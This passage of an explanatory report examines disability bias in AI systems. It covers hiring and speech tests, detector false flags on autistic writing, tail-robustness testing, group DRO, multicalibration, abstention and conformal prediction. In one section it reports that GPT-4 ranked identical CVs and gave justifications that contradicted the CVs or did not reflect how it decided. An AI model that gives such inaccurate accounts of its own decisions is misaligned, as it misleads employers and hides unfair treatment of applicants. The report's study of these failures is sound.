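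*Investigating Normative Bias in AI-mediated Cross-neurotype Communication* (Haroon, Haroon and colleagues, 2025) examined ways of speaking that are common among autistic people. The researchers used GPT-4o to write 300 short dialogues in which one person is direct or takes words literally, and a board of autistic advisers revised them. In one dialogue, one person says "His words cut like a knife", and the other asks whether anyone is bleeding. The researchers then asked GPT-4o which speaker, if either, needed to communicate better.

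GPT-4o regularly picked the direct or literal speaker as the one who needed to improve, describing their replies as "tactless" or "lacking empathy". It rarely found fault with the other speaker. When the prompt mentioned autism and neurodiversity, the model more often decided that neither needed to improve, but it still criticised the direct speaker in many cases. Human readers would probably find some of the dialogues blunt too, such as one in which a speaker tells somebody who wants to take up photography not to get their hopes up. The experiment shows that GPT-4o applies a common social standard, which is reasonable when someone asks for advice on tact but would be a mistake when scoring applicants for a job in which tact hardly matters.

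When a user discloses a disability, a model's answer can also draw on stereotypes. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026) compared the advice that language models gave to users who did and did not say they were autistic, and interviewed 11 autistic people about the differences. The advice mixed affirmation with stereotyping. An applicant who mentions autism to explain an unusual answer may therefore get a fairer reading from one model and a worse one from another, with no way to know in advance which to expect.

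### Suspected of using AI

Many teachers use software that estimates whether a person or an AI system wrote a text. Autistic students and academics have reported false accusations, which they attribute to a formal or formulaic style. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, tested this by running a detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts, some from forums for autistic people and some from general forums. It flagged 1.9 per cent of posts from the autism forums and 1.5 per cent of the others. Because short texts attract more false flags, the researchers also cut the posts to exactly 300 words, and the figures were then 1.7 and 1.2 per cent.

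That is a difference of five posts in a thousand, but students submit more than one piece of work. If every essay carried the same independent risk, a student who submitted 20 essays would have about a 29 per cent chance of at least one false flag at the higher rate and 21 per cent at the lower. The risks are probably not independent, because people tend to keep the same writing style. Fewer students would then be falsely flagged, but some of them would be flagged repeatedly.

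Chambers and Kelley had to infer who was autistic from where people posted, and some of the posts may have been AI-generated. They also used a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise text from GPT-2, so their rates do not apply to current products. *Style as a Confound* (2026) provides newer evidence that style affects detectors' scores. It compared the scores of 13 detectors on 135,389 academic documents before and after professional editing. Editing changed the scores by a practically significant amount for seven of the detectors. Some detectors rated the edited text as more likely to be AI-generated, and others rated it as less likely. The study did not cover disabled writers.

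### What written reasons are worth

A general-purpose model can generate a plain-language explanation of its score, which the formulas in Arkansas and Idaho could not do, but these explanations are often poor evidence of how the model reached its decision. Glazko and colleagues gave GPT-4 two identical CVs ten times. In three of those trials it ranked one above the other, and in one case its response called a CV the better fit while also stating that the two were the same. The model generated a justification for that ranking even though the candidates did not differ.

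Other explanations contradicted the CVs. GPT-4 faulted the CV that mentioned autism for "less emphasis on leadership roles", although that CV had an extra leadership award. In Kamruzzaman and Kim's experiment, Mistral-7B favoured a candidate because having no disability suggested "he has built a career without needing accommodations". An employer who read that sentence would know that something had gone wrong. But a model can reach the same ranking and give an innocent reason, such as a closer match with the job description, which would leave the employer with no sign of a problem.

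Automatically screening the reasons is unlikely to help much. Phutane and colleagues ran their conversations through widely used safety tools, including OpenAI's moderation system, and the tools flagged none of them. A better check is to change the fact cited in the model's explanation and run the model again. If the explanation attributes a low score to a two-year gap in employment, the score should rise when the gap is removed. The researchers who swapped speakers' clinical profiles used the same logic, and found that the models' transcripts hardly depended on the profiles, though a written explanation could easily have listed them as a factor.

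Longer reasoning does not reliably improve a model's judgement. *The Sound of Syntax* tested 15 multimodal models on speech pathology tasks and found that asking for step-by-step reasoning could lower accuracy when a model had to choose among many categories.

### How preference training can favour the majority

After a model has learned to predict text, developers commonly train it on people's choices between pairs of answers. A standard method gives each answer a reward *r* and assumes that

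P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*A − *r*B)))

Suppose 19 raters in 20 prefer a tactful reply to a direct one. A reward model fits these choices when it scores the tactful reply about 2.9 higher, since 1/(1 + e^(−2.9)) is about 0.95. The developer then trains the AI system to earn high rewards, so it learns to write tactful replies almost every time, rather than 19 times in 20. Hiring more raters in the same proportions would only make the estimate of 2.9 more precise. The system can learn the minority's preference only if the training data show who wants which kind of answer, or in which situations.

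This could explain why alignment training increased the disability penalty in the study by Wang and colleagues, who found that disability is underrepresented in alignment data. Other explanations are possible, and a developer could also use alignment training to reduce the penalty by collecting judgements that disabled people and employment specialists had checked. If many employers rely on a few models, one such correction would affect many applicants, just as one uncorrected fault can lead every employer to reject the same person.

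### Whether greater capability narrows the gap

More capable models help people whose speech or photographs are close to what models already handle. GPT-4o transcribed mild dysarthria almost perfectly, and larger versions of CLIP did better with blind people's photographs, though not with the objects that only blind people use. For severe dysarthria, neither GPT-4o nor Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than the best conventional recognisers. Fine-tuning halved Voxtral-Small's errors, which suggests that the model had mainly lacked suitable examples. More capable models have since replaced GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they may do much better. A developer would have to test them on severe dysarthria to show this, because in 2025 high scores on ordinary speech did not predict good results on severe dysarthria.

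The evidence supports a more limited hope for judgements about a person's merit. Wang and colleagues found that language models can be less biased than human employers, but that training a model to behave as people want can increase its bias. More information about disability may even give a model more stereotypes to apply.

The most promising advantage of general-purpose models, their ability to ask the person questions, remains largely untested. In all of these experiments, the model had to judge only from what it was given. A model that asked "Did you say 'souls' or 'soldiers'?" could correct an error that background knowledge could not resolve, provided that the speaker could answer by pressing a button. One that asked an applicant about a gap in employment might get a good explanation, or might force them to disclose an illness. To find out whether questions help, researchers would have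 to compare the model's decisions before and after asking them, and record how much extra time and private information each person had to give.

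## Testing the tail: finding failures that averages hide

Tail-robustness testing means looking for the people a system serves worst and measuring how badly it performs for them. It takes more planning than an ordinary accuracy test because testers have to work out who might be in the tail before recruiting anyone.

### Planning the test

Suppose a medical practice wants a speech system to answer its phone and sort calls into urgent and routine. The practice should first write down the decision and the worst error the system could make. Here the decision is which queue a call joins, and the worst error is putting someone with chest pain in the routine queue. Word error rate would not show this error, because a nearly perfect transcript may be missing only the words "chest pain".

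The practice then lists how callers could differ in each input the phone line depends on: sound, timing and wording. A caller's speech may be slurred or whispered, or may come from a speech-generating device, which Guo and colleagues expected to cause recognition errors too. Someone who stutters may fall silent for several seconds in the middle of "chest". Someone with aphasia may manage only "hurts" and "here", and some people cannot speak on the phone at all. A list of diagnoses would be less useful, because two people with the same diagnosis may sound quite different.

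Trewin and colleagues suggest choosing a set of "outlier" individuals at the start of a project, writing down what should happen for each, and including them in the team. These include people whose data resemble another group's, such as a test-taker who is slow because of typing rather than difficulty with the material.

The testers need to recruit people for every item on the list, and they should count a caller who gives up halfway as a failure. If they treat that call as missing data, the results will leave out the worst-served callers and the system will look better than it is.

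A group's average error rate can hide large differences between its members, as it did among speakers with Parkinson's disease in the 2025 speech challenge. So each person makes enough calls to have an individual error rate, preferably on several days, since fatigue and medication can change how someone speaks.

The practice should set its release limit before anyone sees the results, because it may otherwise accept whatever score the system gets. The limit could be that no group has more than 2 per cent of its urgent calls misrouted and no individual more than 10 per cent. The practice should also decide in advance what to do if the system exceeds the limit for a few people, such as delaying the launch or sending their calls straight to a receptionist.

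The practice has to test again after every update, because a change that helps most callers can make the system work worse for some. Retesting the same people makes such changes easier to detect, because differences between callers no longer affect the comparison. But if a developer keeps adjusting the system to one panel, it will eventually work better for that panel than for other callers, so each round also needs new callers and new sentences.

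### Three ways to combine the errors

Let *e*ᵢ be the share of person *i*'s calls that the system gets wrong. The error of a subgroup *g* with *n*₉ members, and the worst-group error, are

*R*₉ = (sum of *e*ᵢ over the members of *g*) / *n*₉

worst-group error = the largest *R*₉

A third measure does without groups. It ranks all *n* people from the highest error rate to the lowest and averages over the worst-off fraction α:

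CVaR = (sum of the α*n* highest error rates) / α*n*

The abbreviation stands for conditional value at risk, a term from finance, where it describes the average loss in the worst cases.

In the table, ten invented callers each made 50 calls to two systems. The last three rows give the average and the two tail measures, with α set to one fifth.

| Caller | Disability disclosed | System A | System B |
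| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six callers, each | None | 2% | 8% |
| Farid | None | 44% | 22% |
| Gwen | Stutter | 10% | 16% |
| Hugo | Stutter | 12% | 18% |
| Iris | Stutter | 14% | 20% |
| Average error | | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| Worst-group error | | 12% | 18% |
| Mean of the worst-off fifth | | 29% | 21% |

System A has the lower average error and does better in both groups, yet it misroutes nearly half of Farid's calls. He has dysarthria and has not told anyone, so the average for the seven people who disclosed nothing hides his result. System B does better on the mean over the worst-off fifth because that measure averages the two highest error rates, regardless of group. Had Farid disclosed his dysarthria, he would have been a group of one, and System B would also have had the lower worst-group error, at 22 per cent compared with 44 per cent for System A.

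*PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) defines CVaR as the highest average error that reweighting the population can produce if no part gets more than 1/α times its usual weight. With ten callers and α at one fifth, a caller's weight can rise from a tenth to at most a half, so the worst reweighting puts half the weight on each of the two worst-served callers.

*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) also works in the other direction, starting with a limit on acceptable error and finding how large a subpopulation must be to guarantee that its error stays within that limit. If the limit were 25 per cent, System B would pass for any set of these ten callers, but System A would be certain to pass only for sets of three or more.

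The worst-off fraction includes some people who were only unlucky on the day. If 100 callers all had a true error rate of 10 per cent and made 20 calls each, the five with the worst results would average about 25 per cent. Testers can correct for this by using half of each person's calls to identify the worst-off and the other half to measure their error rate.

A high error rate may also reflect a hard task. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), a study of patient subgroups, points out that the best achievable result can differ between groups. For the phone line, a sensible benchmark would be an experienced receptionist listening to the same calls.

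### How many people a test needs

Suppose that the system works acceptably for all *n* people in a test. If it would really fail a share *p* of people like them, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest *p* that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence, set this chance to 0.05 and take logarithms:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. To show that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, testers therefore need to try the system on about 300 people and see no failures.

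If the group makes up 0.2 per cent of the population, a random sample would have to include 150,000 people to contain 300 of its members. The same sample might also supply the 300 members needed from each of ten such groups, but hardly any organisation could run a test that large.

Even 300 people may not be enough to show that a good system meets the limit. If the true failure rate is 0.5 per cent, half the limit, a test of 300 people has only a 22 per cent chance of producing no failures. A single failure raises the upper bound to about 1.6 per cent. A plan that allows for one failure needs about 475 people. The testers have to choose that number in advance, because adding people until the result looks good would invalidate the confidence level.

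Small tests are much better at finding serious failures than at ruling them out. If a system fails 30 per cent of a group, testing ten members will find at least one failure 97 per cent of the time. But if all ten succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26 per cent. An organisation that can find only ten people with a rare condition should still test with them, but not describe a good result as proof that the system works for the group.

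Thirty recordings from each of ten people do not amount to 300 people. With *m* recordings from each of *n* people, the effective sample size is roughly

*nm* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between failures on the same person's recordings. If failures were unrelated, ρ would be 0 and the effective size would be 300. At 0.5 it is 19, and at 1, when the system either always or never fails a given person, it is 10. Extra recordings give a more precise error rate for each of the ten people but hardly any information about an eleventh.

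Large datasets do not necessarily avoid the problem. The 2021 comparison on patient subgroups still produced imprecise estimates because some groups were small and the outcomes being studied were rare.

### Recruits, altered inputs and hostile testers

Targeted recruitment reduces the number of people needed from 150,000 to 300. The testers approach disability organisations, clinics and online communities, and ask for the kinds of people on their list. But volunteers tend to have a diagnosis, good contacts and energy to spare. Someone whose speech is so hard to understand that they avoid the phone is unlikely to volunteer for a phone test. The 3/*n* bound therefore applies to people like the volunteers, who may be easier to serve than the rest of the group. Targeted recruitment also can't find anyone the list left out.

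Developers can also alter the inputs they already have. They might take an ordinary recording of "I have chest pain", insert three seconds of silence before the last word, and check that the call still goes to the urgent queue. In a hiring test, they could add 70 seconds to every response time, as a screen reader might, and check whether the score changes. The score should stay the same if speed is not part of the job. For a pedestrian detector, they can change the posture of a simulated figure or put it in a wheelchair.

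Each altered input can be compared with its original, so any difference in the result must come from the alteration. The developers can also increase the alteration gradually. Lengthening the pause from half a second to five seconds would show when the phone line stops taking input, and a speech therapist could say how many real stuttering blocks last longer than that.

If a system fails on an altered recording, that is good evidence of a weakness, but a pass is much weaker evidence that the system is safe. During a real block, the speaker may strain, breathe audibly or repeat a sound, and may then switch to an easier word, none of which inserted silence reproduces. A developer who has never listened to people who stutter may simulate the wrong thing altogether.

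Models that generate whole synthetic records have a similar limit. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) found that its synthetic test data gave better worst-case estimates of subgroup performance than the real test data, because a small real sample can be badly off by chance. However, a generator also learns from real examples. If those include nobody who uses a speech device, it has no basis for producing realistic calls from someone who does.

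In adversarial testing, the practice pays disabled people to make the phone line fail in any way they can. They know which words they tend to avoid, what happens to their speech late in the day and how their device sounds on a bad connection. Trewin and colleagues recommend that outlier individuals also test the mechanisms for dealing with failure, which here would mean trying to get through to the receptionist. If ten testers cause 20 failures in an afternoon, this doesn't show how often ordinary calls fail, because the testers were trying to cause failures. The testing is useful because it finds problems that nobody had put on the list, and the practice can then recruit testers for those problems.

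Software can also search for failing clusters. Given past calls and the queue each should have joined, it can look for combinations of features, such as long silences followed by short answers, that have unusually high error rates. This may uncover people who disclosed nothing and whom the testers did not think of. But the software can only find clusters that show up in the recorded features, and it will also flag some by chance. If it checks 1,000 clusters that have no real problem, each at the usual 5 per cent significance level, it will flag about 50 of them. The testers need to check the flagged clusters against new calls to find out which have a real problem.

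### Training for the worst-off group

When a test reveals a badly served group, the developer can collect more data from it or change what training minimises. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

choose the model that minimises max (average loss in group *g*)

where the maximum is over all the groups. Because the average over any mixture of groups cannot exceed the largest group's loss, a limit on the worst group holds however the mixture changes. The developer has to know which group each training example belongs to, although the finished model does not need to be told.

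*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tested the method on photographs of birds. Waterbirds usually appeared against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed one on land. A model trained in the ordinary way classified 97.3 per cent of test images correctly, but only 60.0 per cent of those in its worst group.

Switching to group DRO did not reliably help at first. On a second dataset, of celebrity faces, worst-group accuracy on new images was 41.1 per cent with either method. The networks were large enough to fit almost every training example, so even the worst group's training loss was close to zero, which left group DRO little to improve.

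Group DRO worked much better with a strong regularisation penalty, which kept the networks from fitting every example.

| Test set | Training with a strong penalty | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birds | Ordinary | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Birds | Group DRO | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Faces | Ordinary | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| Faces | Group DRO | 93.5% | 86.7% |

Under ordinary training, the penalty made the model worse on the rare cases, as Feldman's theory would predict. Worst-group accuracy on the birds fell from 60.0 to 21.3 per cent. Group DRO pushes the model towards a rule that covers those cases.

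Its guarantee covers only the training loss of the named groups. People in a group can still differ from the members the model learned from. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that one robust method's worst-group accuracy on the face data fell by about 34.7 per cent when the make-up of the minority group changed. A developer who trains on "people who stutter" faces the same risk if a caller stutters differently from the people in the training data. In the 2021 comparison on patient subgroups, no robust method consistently beat ordinary training. Robust training is worth trying, but developers still need to test the result.

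Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, offer a method for developers who have no group labels. They need only assume that every group makes up at least a share α of the population. The method considers all reweightings of the data within a certain distance of the original, measured by a statistic called chi-squared divergence. If that distance is (1/α − 1)², it is large enough to include the reweighting that puts all the weight on any one group. The worst loss over all the reweightings is therefore an upper bound on every group's loss. In practice, the developer minimises

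the average of max(loss − η, 0)²

where η is a cut-off. Examples with a loss below η drop out, and those far above it count heavily.

The researchers tried this on an autocomplete system, asking crowd workers to retype tweets in either African-American or standard American English. For African-American English, the minority dialect, median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of people willing to keep using the system rose from 70 to 85 per cent. It fell slightly for standard American English. Retention matters because people who get poor service leave, so the next version has even less of their data to learn from. This may already have happened with people who stutter and have given up on voice assistants.

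For very small groups, the guarantee can be meaningless. If a system misjudges 3 per cent of everyone, it could misjudge every member of a group that makes up 0.2 per cent. Without knowing who belongs to the group, we cannot rule this out from the overall pattern of errors. The method also gives extra weight to wrongly labelled records, which can be hard to tell from rare people because both have high losses. Hashimoto and colleagues call it unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans and admissions, where the people it protects may not be the ones who have faced discrimination. The survey *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (2022) makes the more modest claim that replacing the average with a risk measure can make performance more uniform when nobody has recorded the sensitive characteristic.

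### Making probabilities right for smaller groups

Some systems give a probability and leave the decision to someone else. That probability can be right on average but badly wrong for one group. If the phone line rates 1,000 calls as 20 per cent likely to be urgent and 200 of them are, it is well calibrated at that value. But if 100 of those calls contain long pauses and 60 of the 100 are urgent, the rate for callers who pause is 60 per cent, three times the rating. The other 900 calls include 140 urgent ones, or about 16 per cent.

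Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed a stricter requirement called multicalibration. For every group *S* in a large collection, and every predicted value *v*,

|actual rate among members of *S* given the prediction *v* − *v*| ≤ tolerance

with an allowance for sets too small to measure. The groups can overlap, and might include every combination of up to four recorded attributes. The algorithm looks for a group and a predicted value that break the rule, corrects those predictions and searches again until it finds no more violations. In the example, it would raise the callers who pause to about 60 per cent and lower the rest to about 16. These corrections cost little or nothing in overall accuracy.

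The guarantee covers every group in the collection above a minimum size, if there is enough data. The researchers' upper limit on the number of examples needed grows as 1/γ^1.5, where γ is the smallest group's share of the population, so protecting groups a tenth of the size could take about 32 times as much data. The method also cannot help a group that the data do not identify. If nobody recorded the pauses, those callers stay at 20 per cent. If receptionists used to mark these callers' requests as routine because they could not understand them, multicalibration would reproduce their mistakes.

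*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that Meta uses in hundreds of its models. Developers name the features that matter, such as age and country, and the software finds the groups. It fits decision trees that use those features and the model's predictions to locate errors, corrects those errors, and repeats the process on the corrected predictions. In live comparisons, it significantly outperformed a standard calibration method for 24 of 27 models.

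The software tries to avoid fitting chance patterns by stopping when the average loss on held-out data no longer falls and by limiting how small a branch of a tree can be. Both precautions are sensible, but they probably leave the smallest groups uncorrected. A developer who uses this method still has to test those groups separately.

Changing a threshold sometimes helps the worst-served group more than changing the training method. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, studied models that return a set of possible labels, using the same kinds of bird and face images as Sagawa and colleagues. The sets were meant to contain the right label 90 per cent of the time. With one threshold for everyone, an ordinary model's sets did so 89 per cent of the time overall but only 51 per cent for its worst group. With a separate threshold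 for each group, the worst group's figure was between 86 and 88 per cent, averaged over training methods, with no retraining. The choice of training method changed that figure by up to 35.8 percentage points with a shared threshold, but by no more than 2.4 points with separate ones. To use separate thresholds for disabled people, though, a system would have to know or guess who belongs to which group.

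### What disclosure costs

Testing by subgroup requires people to say that they are disabled, which many have good reason not to do. Removing names offers limited protection to someone whose data are unusual. In a town of 50,000, about 100 residents will have a condition that affects 0.2 per cent of people. If the data also include sex, a ten-year age band and one of ten neighbourhoods, often only one person will fit. Trewin and colleagues give the example of the only person in a community who receives deliveries of colostomy bags, whose shopping records would identify them.

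In *The Limits of Representation* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the disability rights scholar Philippa Duell-Piening argues that regulators should be wary of calls for ever more disability data. Some groups may be too small and varied for anyone to represent them fully, and rare records may be especially easy to extract from a trained model. Organisations can also pressure people to disclose a disability by making disclosure a condition of an essential service. She argues that collecting the data is harder to justify as necessary if they may not fix the bias.

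Her case is stronger against collecting data in bulk for training than against testing, which can work with a few hundred willing people and does not require everyone who phones a doctor to reveal a diagnosis. The gains from training on volunteers' speech also show that more data sometimes helps a great deal. But the objection about choice applies to tests too, and people should be able to refuse or withdraw without losing the service.

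Good test design can reduce what people have to reveal. Measuring the worst-off fraction requires each person's error rate but no diagnosis, so it would have caught Farid's problem without him disclosing anything. When testers need groups, they can ask about what affects the system, such as whether someone uses a screen reader. A disability organisation could hold the recordings and run developers' systems on them, much as the speech challenge kept its test recordings on a private server. Published results can also expose people. If testers publish that the system failed one of the three local people with a named condition, neighbours may be able to work out who it was.

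### What Canada's standard asks of testing

Accessibility Standards Canada covers many of these steps in CAN-ASC-6.2, its voluntary standard on accessible and equitable AI. Organisations that follow it must check that a system's accuracy, reliability and robustness are comparable for disabled people and everyone else. They must report disaggregated results and choose accuracy criteria that capture possible harm to disabled people who are outliers in the data. They must also avoid synthetic data that don't reflect the variety of disabled people's experience.

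Whether an organisation builds, buys or customises a system that affects disabled people, it must pay disabled people or their organisations to test the system's accessibility before using it. A buyer must also involve them in an impact assessment and have neutral experts verify that the system meets the criteria before the purchase is final. National disability organisations and accessibility experts help set the thresholds for unacceptable risk, so a developer cannot choose its release limit alone. If the system later deteriorates and no longer meets the criteria, the organisation must stop using it until it has fixed the problem.

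The standard also prohibits organisations from citing a lack of quantifiable certainty to delay protection against serious or irreversible harm. This matters for rare conditions, because a developer could otherwise dismiss two failures among ten testers as too few to prove anything.

An annex applies the idea to an invented set of face data from 100,000 people, more than 90 per cent of them without disabilities. According to the annex, the data would be appropriate for a tool that helps flight attendants check passports, as long as a person can identify travellers without delay, but inappropriate for one that controls a building's door with no human oversight or other way in.

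The standard gives no sample sizes, error measures or numerical limits. According to its introduction, precise technical requirements could not keep up with changes in AI or cover the diversity of disabled people, and more detailed guidance will follow. Until then, an organisation might try to satisfy the reporting rule with one figure for all disabled people, which could hide a failure that affects only some of them.

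Paid accessibility testing can also miss unfair scoring. A blind tester could confirm that a hiring assessment works with a screen reader and never learn that it had marked them down for being slow. To find that out, the organisation would have to show testers their scores and compare those scores with how well the testers can do the job.

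## When a system can tell that it should not decide

Even careful testing will miss some of the people a system is later used on. One safeguard, which researchers call abstention or selective prediction, is to let the system decide only the cases it is likely to get right and refer the rest to a human. The medical practice's phone line, for instance, could sort most calls itself but put a caller through to the receptionist when its estimate of the call's urgency is too uncertain.

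Referring more cases to staff should leave fewer errors among the decisions the system makes itself, but it takes up staff time and makes people wait. The benefit depends on whether the system refers the right cases. Developers can set it to select cases by the model's confidence, by how closely a case resembles the training data, by how many answers the model cannot rule out, or by how the model's likely accuracy compares with a human's.

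### A confidence threshold

The simplest method needs only the model's confidence in its answer, such as the probability it assigns to "routine". If the confidence reaches a threshold, the system decides the case; otherwise, it refers the case. A developer can use past cases with known answers to set the threshold so that, say, no more than 5 per cent of the system's own decisions are wrong. For new cases from the same population, the error rate should stay close to 5 per cent on average, but it could be much higher for any particular subgroup.

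The method works only if wrong answers tend to get lower confidence than right ones. That can fail for atypical people, because a model may be very confident about cases far from its training data.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested the effect on five datasets: celebrity photographs, bird photographs, chest X-rays, online comments and sentence pairs. Each dataset contained a cue that was right for most examples but misleading for a small group. In the X-rays, for example, many patients with fluid around the lungs already had a chest tube, so a model could learn to look for the tube. It would then miss the fluid in patients without a tube, some of whom might be undiagnosed.

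Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models abstained more. On the sentence pairs, abstaining on half the cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65 to 75 per cent, but the next-worst group's rose from 77 to 95 per cent, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. The worst group's accuracy fell on the celebrity photographs, and on the other three datasets it sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell.

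The researchers also proved when abstention makes a group's results worse. They defined a case's margin as the model's confidence if its answer is right, and the negative of that confidence if it is wrong. If a group's margins follow a bell curve, or any of a broad family of symmetric shapes, raising the threshold improves the group's accuracy if it started at 50 per cent or more and reduces it if it started below that.

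The table shows an invented example. Both groups' margins follow bell curves with the same spread, and the system refers every case whose margin is within one standard deviation of zero.

| Group | Accuracy with no referral | Share the system decides | Accuracy on those cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most people | 90% | 62% | 98% |
| Atypical group | 40% | 33% | 32% |

The system refers two-thirds of the atypical group and still misjudges about two-thirds of those it keeps.

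Jones and colleagues found that abstention worked better in models trained with group DRO to protect the worst-performing group. These models had similar accuracy across groups before abstaining, and abstention consistently improved accuracy for the worst-performing group.

How evenly abstention affects different groups varies from system to system, so a developer has to measure it for each one. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examined models that predict pupils' answers, and found that they abstained on 19 to 22 per cent of cases whatever the pupil's recorded gender, but on 22 to 29 per cent for older pupils and 15 to 18 per cent for younger ones. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) found that, on income and reoffending data, ordinary abstention widened the differences between groups in error rates and in how often people received a favourable decision.

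### Does the case resemble the training data?

Out-of-distribution detection tries to identify unfamiliar cases directly. It takes the new case, the features the model extracts from it and a summary of the training data, then refers the case if a score of unfamiliarity exceeds a threshold. A common score is the squared Mahalanobis distance:

distance² = (*z* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*)

Here *z* is the new case's list of features, *μ* is the average list for the nearest class, and Σ describes how the features vary. With only one feature, the distance is the number of standard deviations from the average.

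A distance check could help the skilled applicant whose screen reader raised their response time to 100 seconds a question, and whom a simple classifier confidently labelled "less skilled". If less skilled applicants average 50 seconds with a standard deviation of 10, this applicant is five standard deviations above their average and even further from the skilled group. The check would refer the case to a person despite the classifier's confidence.

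The developer can set the threshold so that the check passes, say, 95 per cent of familiar cases. That limits false alarms but guarantees nothing about how many unfamiliar cases the check will catch.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the approach has a basic flaw, because a classifier learns only the features that separate its own classes, and these may not reveal that something is new. The researchers trained a model on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the distance score to pick out dogs. Dogs scored higher than familiar pictures only about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

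Scores based on the model's confidence did badly too. When set to accept 95 per cent of familiar images, they let through more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones on average across 14 models. They also confused unfamiliar images with ambiguous ones, such as an ordinary photograph containing several objects. Larger models did better, but even the largest could not separate all the unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

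Developers sometimes train a model to be uncertain about odd examples. In one test, this improved detection of unusual inputs on most benchmarks but cut accuracy by more than 10 per cent on altered versions of familiar images. If the same happened with data about people, a system that became better at flagging unusual voices could become worse at understanding them.

These experiments used objects and text, so the miss rates do not apply directly to disabled people. A high score also shows only that a person is unusual, not that the system is wrong about them. A speech recogniser might transcribe a rare voice perfectly, and referral would then only cause delay.

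### Answer sets with a guarantee

Conformal prediction gives a set or range of answers instead of a single one, and makes it large enough to contain the right answer with a chosen probability. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a standard version that uses any trained model and some calibration cases, which have known answers and were not used in training.

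Suppose a formula predicts how many hours of care people need each week, and the state has 99 calibration cases. To get a 90 per cent guarantee, it would:

1. calculate how far the formula's prediction was from each person's actual need
2. sort these errors from smallest to largest and take the 90th, since 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90
3. add that error to each new prediction, and subtract it, to get a range.

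If the 90th error is 8 hours and the formula predicts 30 hours for a new applicant, the range is 22 to 38 hours.

This version gives everyone a range of the same width, so the width can't be used to decide whom to refer. When a model chooses between labels, the sets of possible labels vary in size. The phone line could act when the set contains only "urgent" or only "routine", and refer the caller otherwise.

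The set or range is guaranteed to contain the right answer at least 90 per cent of the time. This share is called coverage. The guarantee holds for any model and any pattern in the data, as long as new people come from the same population as the calibration cases, but only as an average over everyone.

In a population of 100,000, a group of 0.2 per cent has 200 members. If the range is wrong for all 200 but right for 90,000 of the other 99,800 people, coverage is exactly 90 per cent. The guarantee allows 10,000 people to get a wrong range, and nothing prevents them from including the whole group. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, give a general limit. If the guarantee allows a miss rate of α, a group that makes up a share π of the population can fall short of the target by at most

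α(1 − π)/π

For α = 0.1 and π = 0.002, this is 49.9, or 4,990 percentage points, so it rules out nothing. A 90 per cent guarantee ensures that the range is right for at least some members of a group only if the group makes up more than a tenth of the population.

### Why nobody can promise coverage to each individual

An applicant would prefer a guarantee that the range has a 90 per cent chance of being right for people exactly like them. Barber and colleagues restate a theorem showing that such a guarantee is useless without assumptions about the data. A method that provides it for every possible person under every possible distribution must produce ranges of infinite average length for almost everyone whose exact combination of features does not recur. With no identical person in the data, the method cannot rule out that the applicant's needs differ sharply from those of the most similar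 people.

Barber and colleagues then proved that a weaker guarantee hardly helps. Suppose the method must achieve 90 per cent coverage for every group that makes up at least 0.2 per cent of the population, however the group is defined. Its ranges will be essentially as wide as those of an ordinary method with an allowed miss rate of 0.1 × 0.002, which means 99.98 per cent coverage for the whole population. The ordinary method would need at least 4,999 calibration cases to produce a finite range, and with exactly that many, the largest error among them would set the width of the range.

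A developer who names the groups in advance can do much more. The simplest method is to calibrate each group separately, so that the guarantee holds on average within each group. For 90 per cent coverage, a group needs at least nine calibration cases. With only nine, the range depends on the largest error among them, so results vary greatly from one batch to another. About one batch in seven would give a true coverage below 80 per cent.

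When Zhong and colleagues forecast measurements used to track Alzheimer's disease, standard methods fell short of the coverage target for the highest-risk subgroup in 57 of 68 checks. In one set of patients, a shared range gave 86.7 per cent coverage for those with two copies of a high-risk gene variant, against a target of 90. Calibrating separately for this group reduced coverage to 55.6 per cent, because each calibration set contained so few of these patients and the researchers used the largest available error instead of an infinite range. Reusing the data to provide more calibration cases raised coverage to 91.1 per cent, but made the ranges about 1.6 times as wide as ordinary ones. The coverage figures for this group come from only 45 visits.

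Separate calibration requires groups that do not overlap, but someone may be both deaf and autistic. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) handles overlapping groups, with an error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the average number of cases per group. But calibrating by group can enlarge everyone's answer sets to protect the hardest group, as Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*.

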